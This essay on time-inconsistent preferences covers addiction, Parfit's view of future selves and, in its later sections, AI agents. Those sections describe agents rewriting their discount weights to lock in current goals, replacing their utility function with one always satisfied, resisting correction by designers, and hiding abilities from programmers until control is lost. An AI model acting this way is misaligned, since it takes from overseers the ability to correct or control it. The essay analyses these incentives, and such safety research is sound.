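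Cues alone don't explain why the Orthodox smokers in the earlier example have no urge to smoke on the Sabbath, since a packet of cigarettes looks the same on Saturday as on Friday. Bernheim and Rangel's model could allow for this if a cue works only when the person expects she might use the drug, but that expectation is central to Ainslie's account.

The neuroscientist Marc Lewis argues that addiction is a deeply learned habit rather than a disease. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, Ainslie (2016) agrees that addicts still make choices, and notes that most quit without therapy. But he thinks repetition alone can't explain why addictions are so hard to change, since mere routines are easy to break.

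Some experiments support the habit explanation. In laboratory tasks with small payments, people with addictions adjusted more slowly than others when the cues changed. Ainslie replies that these tasks involve nothing like the harms of addiction, which should give people a strong reason to be attentive. He describes bad habits as "the junk heap of failed good habits". In his view, an addiction becomes entrenched because a person repeatedly tries to control it, fails, and then gives up, like the student who decided that she couldn't talk in class.

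Ainslie adds another explanation for why addicts continue even when they expect illness or prison. Outcomes years away are worth little after discounting compared with immediate comfort, so people make distant goals matter by imagining them in ways that are rewarding now. Drugs and absorbing games can displace this imagining, so that a person still knows the risks but cares less about them. He concedes that controlled experiments probably can't separate this process from failed bargaining, so for now it is more a proposal than a tested explanation.

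### Which theory fits which facts?

The theory of rational addiction correctly predicted that smokers respond to a tax before it takes effect, which backward-looking theories of habit did not predict. Gruber and Köszegi confirmed this response with a better test than the original one. The theory also explains why quitting abruptly can make sense and why a price rise has a greater effect over years than over months. It may be the right explanation for someone who uses a drug steadily, understands the risks and doesn't want restrictions.

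The rational-addiction model has much more trouble explaining why people tear up money, set limits on their own phones or report being happier under a tax. Beta–delta models explain these facts while keeping the foresight and the stock of past use. Cue-triggered models are more useful when someone relapses suddenly in a familiar place, with no new information or change in price. In both kinds of model, a lapse matters only through its effects on the stock or on sensitivity to cues. If two recovering drinkers consume the same amount in the same surroundings, but only one regards it as a broken promise, the bargaining account predicts that this drinker is more likely to keep drinking.

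## Must a person care equally about every future self?

A boy starts smoking because he enjoys it, and he hardly cares that it may give him a painful death in fifty years. If he discounts the future at a steep but constant rate, his preferences will never reverse, so nobody can accuse him of inconsistency. Many philosophers would still call him irrational because they accept temporal neutrality, the view that a person should not care more or less about a benefit or harm just because of when it occurs in her life. On this view, she may still discount a distant reward because it is uncertain.

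The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person must care equally about every future self. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* notes that John Rawls agreed with him on this, though he disagreed with him about much else. Parfit (1984) argued that they were wrong in *Reasons and Persons*, the source of the example of the boy.

### Favouring oneself and favouring the present

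Sidgwick's requirement is part of the self-interest theory, in which a rational person's supreme aim is that her own life should go as well as possible. The theory lets her favour herself over other people but not today over next year. Parfit thinks this combination is unstable. A person can ask why she should sacrifice her own happiness for a stranger's greater happiness, but she can also ask why she should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one later. If it is reasonable for her to give special weight to herself, defenders of the theory need to explain why it is unreasonable to give special weight to the present.

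Parfit defends a rival to the self-interest theory, the present-aim theory, in which a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires she has when she acts. In his preferred version, some desires are irrational in themselves and don't count. For example, he imagines a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday.

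Parfit also imagines Proximus, who knows all the facts and will accept a worse pain if it comes later. The best objection to Proximus is that a pain hurts no less for being further in the future. A self-interest theorist can't use this objection, because a pain also hurts no less for being someone else's. She can reply that the later pain will still be Proximus's own. Parfit answers that this only points out that times and people are different, without showing why it should matter whose pain it is but not when it comes.

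This doesn't prove that Proximus is rational. Someone could equally conclude that nobody should favour the present or herself. But the self-interest theorist has to defend her position against critics on both sides.

### Less of the same person

Parfit's other argument starts from what makes someone the same person over time. He is a reductionist: he thinks a person's continued existence consists only of more particular facts about her body, brain and mental life, with no soul or other separate thing that must also continue. He compares persons to nations, which exist but consist only of citizens living together in certain ways on a territory.

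The mental facts include psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees. A woman of eighty may remember little of what she did at twenty and keep few of the aims she had then. She is still psychologically continuous with the twenty-year-old, because a chain of strong day-to-day connections joins them.

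To show that psychological continuity and connectedness matter more than identity, Parfit imagines that he divides into two people, each with his memories and character. He can't be both, since they are different people. Yet his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. If so, continuity and connectedness are his two reasons for special concern about his own future, and connectedness weakens with time. He concludes that a person may rationally care less about a future self to whom she is less connected.

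A self-interest theorist might reply that every part of a person's future is equally hers. Parfit accepts this but thinks it is trivial. A man's children and his distant cousins are equally his relatives in the same sense, but that would not entitle the cousins to equal shares of his estate.

The weakest step in the argument is from less connectedness to less concern. Parfit once argued that it is never irrational to give a relation less importance when it is weaker. Shelly Kagan objected that this assumes the conclusion, since connectedness could be an exception. Parfit conceded the point and relied instead on comparisons with friendship and indebtedness, which matter less when they are weaker. But a mother need not care less about her grown-up son because he has changed a lot, so the argument depends on which relation connectedness is compared to.

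Parfit still thinks the boy deserves criticism, and proposes that the criticism be moral. The boy regards himself at sixty-five rather as he regards his friends' aged parents, and it would be wrong to expose them to a painful death for small pleasures. Like future generations, future selves have no vote and can't defend themselves. Parfit concludes that great imprudence is seriously wrong, which strengthens the case for preventing it by force. He grants that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders often can't tell what is a mistake.

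Most people think someone may take risks with his own health that he may not impose on others. Parfit's proposal limits that freedom, because the weaker the connection between the boy and the old man, the less the boy can consent on the old man's behalf.

### What shape is the discount?

Parfit doesn't give a formula for turning connectedness into concern. The simplest formula weights each future reward by the share of a person's present connections that will remain when it arrives. If connectedness falls by a tenth each year, a reward t years away has a weight of 0.9^t. This is exponential discounting, so the person won't change her plans merely because time passes. But she gives herself in forty years only about 1.5% of the weight she gives herself today.

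Other patterns make her change her mind. Suppose she can have 60 units of wellbeing on a certain date or 100 units ten years later, and she always measures connectedness from the present. Each cell shows the value of the 60 units, then the value of the 100.

| Connectedness after 10, 20 and 30 years | 20 years before the 60 | 10 years before | When the 60 is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily: 35%, 12%, 4% | 7.3 / 4.2 | 20.9 / 12.2 | 60 / 34.9 |
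| Falls fast, then slowly: 50%, 40%, 35% | 24 / 35 | 30 / 40 | 60 / 50 |
| Falls slowly, then fast: 95%, 80%, 45% | 48 / 45 | 57 / 80 | 60 / 95 |

If her concern for her future selves falls steadily with time, she prefers the earlier reward of 60 at every date. If it falls quickly at first and then more slowly, she plans to wait for the later reward but then takes the 60, as a hyperbolic discounter might.

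Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that connectedness will tend to fall fast at first because some connections are more fragile than others. In his deliberately exaggerated example, half of a person's connections are memories, which she loses at 50% a day, and half are character traits, which she loses at 20% a day. She keeps 65% of her connections over the first day, 68% of the remainder over the second and 72% over the third, because the connections that survive are mostly the durable ones. Sozou's hyperbola came from a similar average, but Ahmed's agent starts each day with new memories and measures her connections afresh, so unlike Sozou's survivor she has no reason to become more patient.

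Ahmed objects that this agent, like the victim of a money pump, will accept trades that leave her worse off. Suppose Alice expects 60 units of wellbeing on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday her preference has shifted towards the earlier day, and she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day instead of 60. Giving some weight to continuity doesn't solve the problem, because continuity then acts like one more connection that breaks very slowly.

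Alice could avoid the loss by becoming more patient with age at exactly the rate that keeps her plans consistent. Ahmed sees no reason why the length of her past should affect her concern for her future. If people's characters become more settled as they get older, that may be a reason, but it would be a coincidence if they settled at the required rate.

Parfit expected a different curve. He wrote that his discount rate "will seldom apply over the near future", because a person is almost as closely connected to herself next month as to herself tomorrow. His curve is closer to the one in the last row of the table, where the preference reverses in the other direction. She prefers the earlier reward when it is far away, but becomes willing to wait as it approaches. Which curve is right depends on whether passing memories matter much compared with lasting traits and aims. If they don't, weak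 connectedness might help to explain why people neglect their old age, but it can't explain why Cheever wanted whiskey at noon and regretted it by three in the morning.

### Can each self be rational when the whole person loses?

Ahmed's objection assumes that choices on different days must fit together. Brian Hedden denies this in his 2015 book *Reasons without Persons*. He argues that what is rational for someone at a particular time depends only on her state of mind then, and that her attitudes at other times matter no more to it than other people's attitudes do. One of his reasons is that we can judge whether a belief is reasonable without settling puzzles about identity, such as whether someone who steps out of a teleporter is the person who stepped in.

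In Hedden's view, Alice may have chosen rationally on both days. Her loss is like that of the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, and we don't conclude from their longer sentences that either reasoned badly.

A drawback of this view is that someone who changed her aims every hour and never finished anything could be perfectly rational at every moment. She would also have no reason to carry out a resolution merely because she made it. The view can still accommodate Ainslie's personal rules, because a self who expects a lapse today to cause more lapses has a reason now to resist it.

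Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, criticises the assumption that rational discounting must be exponential. He points out that nobody expects the value of goods to change at a constant rate per pound of weight, and he suggests treating delay more like distance in space. How much a mile matters depends on the journey and on what is at the other end. Similarly, a tenant who must pay her rent on Friday has good reason to value money on Thursday much more than money on Saturday, while a day's delay next month may hardly matter to her.

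A neutralist can accept the tenant's choice, because the tenant cares about eviction rather than the date. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene accepts from Callender's arguments only that if discounting is rational at all, it need not be exponential. Greene thinks the right standard is no discounting for time, a view economists once shared. Callender reports that in 1871 William Stanley Jevons multiplied the value of a future pleasure by its probability and by a fraction for its remoteness, but thought that a person of perfect good sense would leave out the fraction for remoteness.

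### Defences of neutrality

The self-interest theory asks a person to be neutral between the parts of her own life, but not between her life and other people's. David Brink argues that this difference is not arbitrary, because a person is compensated for the sacrifices she makes for her own future. Someone who goes to the dentist today suffers now but benefits later, whereas if she suffers for a stranger's benefit, she gets nothing in return.

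This answers the comparison between "I" and "now" well, but it doesn't settle the argument about connectedness. The dentist's patient is compensated within weeks, but if a woman of twenty makes a sacrifice for herself at eighty, Parfit can say that she is compensated only in the weak sense in which the cousins are relatives.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard accepts for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her the same subject of experience over time, but argues that she still has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent. Even at one moment, a person has conflicting motives and only one body to act with, so she has to settle on something to do. Acting also takes time. To choose a career or a friendship at all, a person must think of whoever will carry it on as herself.

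Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies of this kind fail. Korsgaard's argument explains why a person can't treat next year's self as a stranger while she is in the middle of a plan, but it gives less support to equal concern. A woman may need to identify with the self who will finish her degree and still not have to care as much about a pain at eighty as about the same pain next week.

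Meghan Sullivan attacks the preference for nearer goods more directly in her 2018 book *Time Biases*. She argues that a prudent person wants the rest of her life to go as well as possible, and so shouldn't accept a worse life to get something sooner. She also argues that a difference in date alone is an arbitrary reason for a preference, as it was for the man who ignored Tuesdays. Parfit would say that the appeal to prudence assumes the self-interest theory. The charge of arbitrariness is stronger against Proximus than against someone who discounts for connectedness, because the latter is responding to how much of her present self will remain.

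In *Time Biases*, a review of the book, Campbell (2019) explains that Sullivan also condemns future bias, the tendency to care less about experiences once they are past. Parfit illustrates it with a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. If that hope is reasonable, timing can matter in itself, and neutralists need a special argument against favouring the near future.

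Samuel Scheffler has raised further doubts about neutrality. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025) suggests in reply that neutrality could apply to judgements of social welfare even if people needn't follow it in their personal choices, and that nearly everyone should at least be more neutral than they are.

### Do people discount by connectedness?

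In 2003, Shane Frederick asked people how similar they expected to be to their future selves and measured their discount rates. He found no relation between the two.

Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips did find a link between connectedness and discounting in 2010. According to Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You*, participants in two studies discounted money and other benefits, such as good days at work, less over periods of their lives that they rated as more closely connected. These studies compared periods and not just people, which may be why they found a link when Frederick didn't. But the length of a period could affect both the ratings and the discounting, so in three more studies participants read about characters who went through life-changing events at different points, and chose when those characters should receive benefits. They tended to put benefits before the change.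 These results fit Parfit's idea better, although people may choose differently for characters in a story than for themselves.

In a 2011 paper, Bartels and Oleg Urminsky changed how connected people felt to their future selves. They had graduating students read either that identity changes a great deal in early adulthood or that it stays much the same. Those who read about change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. Bartels and Urminsky later found that feeling connected to the future reduced spending mainly when people were also thinking about what they would have to give up.

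In 2009, Hal Hershfield and his colleagues reported that people who chose more heavily overlapping circles to represent their present and future selves had also saved more. Two years later, his team showed people either their own face or an aged version of it in a virtual mirror. When they then divided an imaginary $1,000, those who had seen the aged face put about $172 into retirement savings, compared with about $80 for the others. In a much larger field trial with bank customers in Mexico, published in 2023, the chance to see an aged photograph of themselves made people somewhat more likely to add to their pensions, but most customers still contributed nothing.

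An aged face may work by making old age easier to imagine rather than by making people feel more connected to it. Parfit proposed a way to separate poor imagination from a real preference for the near future. A volunteer imagines a pain and a pleasure as vividly as possible before learning which will come immediately and which in a year. If his choice still depends on the timing, poor imagination can't be the whole explanation. A similar test could hold vividness constant and vary only how much people expect to change.

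None of these experiments can show that discounting by connectedness is rational. If a short passage about identity makes a student more impatient, she may reasonably ask whether she has learned something about her future or only adopted a way of describing it.

### Selves with different values

Sometimes a person expects to disagree with her future self about what is worth having. *Prudence and Authenticity* (Brink 2003) discusses young radicals who can predict that parenthood and middle age will make them care more about comfort and security. Neutrality appears to require them to subordinate their present ideals to ideals they don't yet hold. Parfit thinks the present-aim theory is right in such cases, because someone acting on a moral belief has no reason to give equal weight to a belief she now thinks mistaken.

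Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats a person's decision much like one made for a group. Each past, present and future self assigns a value to every outcome, and the person chooses by a weighted average of these values. She can rationally set the weights in many different ways. Past selves can count too, for example because she has benefited from their sacrifices.

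Suppose a woman of twenty-five values a life of campaigning at 10 and a career in a bank at 2, and knows that at forty she will value them at 4 and 9. If she gives both selves equal weight, campaigning scores 7 and the bank 5.5. If she gives her present self a quarter of the weight, campaigning scores 5.5 and the bank 7.25. The bank scores higher whenever her present self gets less than about 38% of the weight.

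The calculation assumes that a score of 10 at twenty-five means the same as a score of 10 at forty. Economists face a similar problem when they compare different people's satisfaction, and remembering one's earlier feelings solves only part of it. The averaging also counts each self's values, whatever their merits. If working at the bank would make her delighted with anything the bank did, her future delight would count in favour of joining, although she might regard it as the best reason to stay away. Excluding such values would require a standard for judging them, and the selves may disagree about that standard too.

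The weights can also bring back Strotz's problem. Suppose she gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is present. At twenty-five, campaigning scores 8.5 and the bank 3.75, so she becomes a campaigner. At forty, campaigning scores 5.5 and the bank 7.25, so she leaves for the bank if it will still hire her. She would stick to her plan if each self's weight stayed fixed over time. But then at forty she would have to accept the weight her younger self had chosen for itself, even though she no longer shares that self's values.

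## Would an AI agent with shifting preferences make them consistent?

People can do little to change how steeply they discount the future, but a computer program that could edit its own code might replace its discount function. In an influential argument, Omohundro claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems would instead protect their preferences from change.

Omohundro considers any system that chooses the actions it expects to serve its goals best. A change to its goals would affect everything it did afterwards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his lecture on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books but would burn them if its goals changed. It would then destroy what it values now, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He represents goals by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and concludes that an agent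 will normally keep its current utility function.

He allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that rewards it for storing a different one. It might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, to save memory. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from harming it.

It isn't clear what it would mean for a hyperbolic discounter to protect its preferences. If it keeps its discounting formula and reapplies it each day, its ranking of dated rewards will change, so it can keep the ranking only by changing the formula.

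### Freezing the weights

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's, might change the formula behind its preferences if they shift over time. Its later selves will make choices it now objects to. They are therefore in some sense other agents, and it can gain by changing how they behave, as in Omohundro's revenge example.

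Their agent gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. It could replace this with:

1/(1 + t + m)

Here m is the number of days since the change. Each day, t falls by one and m rises by one, so the weight on each date stays the same.

Suppose the agent can have 60 on day 3 or 100 on day 4. If it makes the change on day 0, it values them at 60/4 = 15 and 100/5 = 20. On day 3, t is 0 for the 60 and 1 for the 100, but m is 3. The values are therefore still 15 and 20, and the agent waits for the 100. If it makes the change on day 3 instead, it fixes the values at 60/1 = 60 and 100/2 = 50, so it takes the 60. The table adds a later choice.

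| Day of the change | 60 on day 3 or 100 on day 4 | 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 15 / 20: waits | 5.5 / 5.6: waits |
| Day 3 | 60 / 50: takes the 60 | 7.5 / 6.7: takes the 60 |
| Never | Plans on day 0 to wait, then takes the 60 | Plans on day 0 to wait, then takes the 60 |

If an agent makes its shifting preferences consistent, the preferences it keeps depend on when it makes the change. Two versions of the agent that make the change at different times can still disagree about a later choice, even though each version's preferences are now stable.

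The frozen formula also makes the agent more patient as it gets older. If it froze its weights on day 0, moving a reward from day 3 to day 4 cuts its value by a fifth, but moving it from day 100 to day 101 cuts it by less than 1%. Sozou's survivor makes exactly the same choices, but she does so because she has learned that the hazard is low. The frozen agent has learned nothing and is patient because it still weighs day 100 as it did on day 0, when that day was far off.

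Freezing the weights also lets the agent give in today without putting its later choices at risk, which a personal rule can't do. Suppose it faces the earlier series of four choices between 60 immediately and 100 a day later. If it freezes its weights today, it still takes today's 60 but waits on the three later occasions, which is the outcome worth 101.6. A person can't count on that outcome because one lapse may lead to others, but the agent's later selves will wait whatever it does today. An agent that can easily rewrite itself therefore doesn't need to bargain with its later selves. Miller and Yampolskiy don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula.

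It is less clear that an AGI would start with hyperbolic preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a utility function that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But we can infer little from the number of possible discount functions about which ones training would produce. Their other suggestion, that an AGI might copy inconsistent preferences from people, is more plausible.

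### Why freezing works

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an exact condition for time consistency. Let w_k(t) be the weight that an agent on day k gives to a reward on day t. The agent is time consistent if and only if, for each day k, there is a number α_k such that:

w_k(t) = α_k × w_0(t), for every day t from k onwards

For the agent's preferences to be consistent, its weights on any two days must be proportional. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If the weights aren't proportional, the agent will rank some pair of rewards differently on the two days.

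The original hyperbolic agent fails this test. On day 0 its weights for days 3 and 4 are 1/4 and 1/5, but on day 3 they are 1 and 1/2, so the first has grown fourfold and the second only two and a half times. After the change on day 0, the weights are still 1/4 and 1/5 on day 3. Lattimore and Hutter show that every consistent scheme reuses the first day's weights, possibly all multiplied by the same number. Strotz's theorem doesn't apply to the new weights because they depend on how long ago the agent changed them as well as on delay.

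Lattimore and Hutter assume that time passes in steps, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the expected value of all remaining rewards eventually shrinks to zero. Hyperbolic weights can violate this last assumption, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. An agent that expected the same reward every day forever would give that future an infinite value. It would also give an infinite value to a future with twice the reward, so it couldn't compare the two. Freezing the formula doesn't solve this, and the agent would need a steeper discount curve or a world in which rewards dwindle.

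They also show how much an agent can lose by being inconsistent. Judged by its preferences on the first day, an agent that keeps changing its plans loses at most roughly the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors therefore do little harm, and an almost consistent agent has little to gain from rewriting itself. But a very inconsistent agent can lose everything. In one example, an agent cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything.

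### Playing against later selves

An agent that can't change its weights can still plan around its later selves, as a sophisticated person does. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the first self can take an outcome it values at 8 or let the second self choose between two outcomes, which the first self values at 9 and 5. The second self values those outcomes at 6 and 9, so it would choose the one worth only 5 to the first self. The first self therefore takes the 8, though it would get the 9 if it could freeze its weights.

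Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, a game of this kind always has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the game never ends. But it may have several. The agent that never collected has two, one in which it would collect at odd-numbered steps and one at even-numbered steps. To find an equilibrium, the agent must also know exactly how its weights will change. They think these difficulties are another reason to give agents consistent weights from the start.

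Researchers are still working on both approaches. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to look for an equilibrium between present and future selves, and describes progress on this problem in continuous time as very limited. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) instead train agents to maximise rewards as weighted on day 0, so the designers in effect freeze the weights. The agent's choices must then depend on the date as well as its situation. Moghimi and colleagues report that this works better than the method of Fedus and colleagues in a simple environment and on Atari games. Their main theorem assumes a known end date. The results show that frozen hyperbolic weights can work well in practice, but they don't show that an agent would choose to freeze its own.

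### Which agents have a reason to change?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests Omohundro's argument mathematically. In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it evaluates its future.

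A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then, so it makes the change. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It therefore rates making the change and not making it equally, and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its altered self would lose more games, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that any changes a realistic agent makes to itself are harmless by the standards of its original utility function.

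The proof assumes that the agent discounts exponentially, optimises perfectly, can change itself in any way at any time, and knows what each change will do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on whether it has modified itself. The last column of the table is an inference about what would happen if the agent discounted hyperbolically instead and considered on day 0 whether to freeze its weights.

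| Agent | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting, 60 on day 3 or 100 on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Switches to a function that is always satisfied | Does the same |
| Ignorant | Is indifferent to changes | Expects to wait anyway, so is indifferent |
| Realistic | Keeps its utility function | Foresees taking the 60, so would give up as much as 5 to freeze its weights |

The realistic agent, which Omohundro's argument describes best, has a reason to change its formula if it discounts hyperbolically. After the change, its later selves agree with one another and have a reason to keep the new formula. They would also have a reason to resist correction by their designers, a problem that Everitt and colleagues note for realistic agents in general. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to choose time-consistent preferences to make an AGI easier to align with human values, but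 consistency is a disadvantage if the programmers choose the wrong preferences.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no incentive either to preserve or to change them. It tests for an incentive to change by capping the value of a future with a new goal at the value of a future with the old one. If the cap alters what the agent should do, the goal encourages tampering. The hyperbolic agent's goal fails this test because the cap would reduce the value of freezing the weights from 20 to 15, which is also the value of leaving them alone. A designer could use the same cap to remove the incentive, but the agent's preferences would still be inconsistent.

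Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any of its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. Similarly, the agent that takes the 60 on day 3 serves the preferences it has that day. This is a good objection to the claim that an agent must protect its goals, but the agent on day 0 still expects to gain 5 by freezing its weights. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias towards preserving them. Other recent work leaves shifting preferences aside. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change.

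### Agents that make mistakes

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop the assumption that the agent is perfect and consider agents with one of four faults: imperfect choices, a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low.

Only imperfect choices make self-modification much more dangerous. Suppose an agent's plans can fall short of the best possible by ε (epsilon), measured from the start. After t steps, the value it stands to lose from then on may have grown to:

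ε/γ^(t − 1)

The possible loss can grow until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could ever get. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45 and the maximum of 10 by step 67. A bad change that takes effect far in the future barely matters to the agent at the start because the agent discounts it so heavily, but its later self bears the full loss.

An agent with the wrong discount factor is too impatient by its designers' standards, but being able to modify itself doesn't make this worse. It chooses perfectly by the same standard at every step, so it never adopts a policy it considers inferior, and it won't correct its impatience.

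Tětek and colleagues also assume exponential discounting, an unlimited ability to self-modify, no human correction, and a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. In their model, utility per step is between 0 and 1, and the future has no end date. Their results describe the worst case, and most imperfect agents might do much better. A hyperbolic agent falls outside their model, but once it froze its weights, it would probably resemble the impatient agent, because it would no longer have a reason to change them. Freezing would be risky if the agent also made mistakes, because an error in how it weighted distant dates would seem trivial on the day of the change, and its later selves might then defend the error.

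### Reasons to leave the preferences alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not freeze its weights. The simplest is that it may be unable to, because its designers locked the utility function or because its preferences are spread through a trained network with no formula to edit. Omohundro doubts that barriers would stop a capable system, since it would treat them as problems to solve. That may be true of a system far more capable than its designers, but a weaker system might still be unable to change one preference without disturbing others.

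The agent might also dislike changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an agent to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person, but knows that such a person will sometimes put strangers before family. She could remove her displeasure at being neglected, but might feel that this would change her too much. The agent would likewise keep its weights if its dislike of change outweighed the benefit. But Omohundro points out that an agent unwilling to edit its own code could build another program to act for it. The agent would reject this option only if it disliked the result as well as the editing.

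The agent has a stronger reason to delay if making the change brings an immediate loss. In the example with four choices, freezing the weights today adds 12.0 to the value of the three later choices. If the change brings a loss of 8 on the day it is made, making it today yields a net gain of 4. Making it tomorrow yields 8, because today the agent gives tomorrow's loss only half weight. Tomorrow's self will face a similar comparison, so the agent may keep putting off the change that would end its procrastination. If it finally makes the change on a day when a reward is due, it will also freeze its preference for that reward.

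When only one choice is at stake, an agent may lose less by using a commitment device than by rewriting its preferences. If rewriting would reduce its payoff by 4 and blocking access to the 60 would reduce it by 1, the agent should block the 60. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an agent could limit its later self's intelligence or information, so that the later self would defer to the earlier one's better judgement. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, and that it fails when the earlier self can't foresee what its successor will face. Rewriting becomes more attractive as later choices become more numerous and varied.

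An agent might also postpone the change to hide its abilities from its programmers until they could no longer control it. But it would then depend on a later self with different preferences to carry out the plan, which is the problem it wanted to solve.

Finally, rewriting might make an agent worse at learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) cites work showing that changes an agent makes to improve its performance can reduce its ability to learn from later correction. Freezing a discount function doesn't have to cause this, because the agent can still revise its beliefs. But the agent must be able to distinguish changes in its discount weights from changes in its information, or it might prevent useful changes of plan, such as the switch that benefits Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird.

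### Preferences that alternate with context

An agent's preferences might also depend on its situation. For example, it might favour speed when its instructions mention a deadline and care when they mention safety. Whether language models have such preferences is an empirical question. The closest formal work, *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), treats state-dependent preferences as another game between successive selves. It distinguishes an agent that commits itself at the start from one that takes its later selves' choices as given. The rest of this argument, about what such an agent would do if it could rewrite itself, is inference.

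Hyperbolic selves disagree only when a reward is near, but the agent's preferences in these two contexts could conflict indefinitely. In either context, the agent would have a reason to make its current preference permanent. Suppose it handles equal numbers of routine and delicate jobs. In the deadline context, it values speed at 7 on the routine jobs and 3 on the delicate ones. In the safety context, it values care at 7 on the delicate jobs and 3 on the routine ones. The table gives the value of each arrangement per period.

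| Arrangement | Value in the deadline context | Value in the safety context |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0 |
| Always careful | 0 | 10 |
| Fast on routine jobs, careful on delicate ones | 7 | 7 |
| No fixed rule, with the contexts taking turns | 5 on average | 5 on average |

If the agent can make an irreversible change at once, it has no reason to compromise. It will make permanent the preferences it has in whichever context it happens to be in when it gains the ability to rewrite itself. Its later preferences will therefore depend on when it gained that ability, as they did for the hyperbolic agent.

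If neither context knows which will get the first chance, each can expect an average of only 5 from a race, minus whatever it loses by racing. Both would do better with the compromise, which is worth 7. But when the chance arrives, the context that has it will prefer 10 to 7, so an agreement made beforehand needs something to enforce it.

Compromise is easier if the agent can undo in one context what it did in the other. Suppose it breaks the compromise in the deadline context by handling every job fast. It gains 3 in that period, but loses 7 in the next if it responds in the safety context by handling every job carefully. Keeping the compromise is better if the agent gives the next period more than 3/7 of the weight of the present one. Because each context recurs, and the agent in each still cares about what happens in the other, it can retaliate in one for what it did in the other. Bratman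 said a person's successive selves cannot do this.

The compromise is worth more than taking turns only because the agent cares most about different jobs in each context. If it cared equally about routine and delicate jobs in both, the compromise would be worth 5 by either context's preferences, the same as taking turns, and its only advantage would be to save the agent the effort of undoing its own work.

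## Do current AI systems show conflict between successive choices?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. It has no discount formula that a programmer could look up and hold constant, so researchers estimate one from its choices, as they do with people. Most studies so far have used questions about imaginary money. Some models' answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve, and others show no stable preference. Neither result is evidence that a model's choice at one time conflicts with its choice at another.

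### Curves fitted to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would choose half the time. If that sum were $2,000 after one year, for example, the delay would have halved the reward's value. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a hyperbola fitted the resulting curve closely and an exponential fitted it poorly. In larger models, the hyperbola generally fitted better and the exponential worse.

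The researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from the main analysis, so this trend doesn't cover them. Mazeika and colleagues also concluded from the hyperbolic shape that larger models care considerably about the future, but the shape alone can't show this, since a hyperbola with a high k leaves little value in a reward five years away. Every choice included an immediate $1,000, so all the delays started from the present. Read's objection that people discount more over a period when they consider it in parts therefore applies here too.

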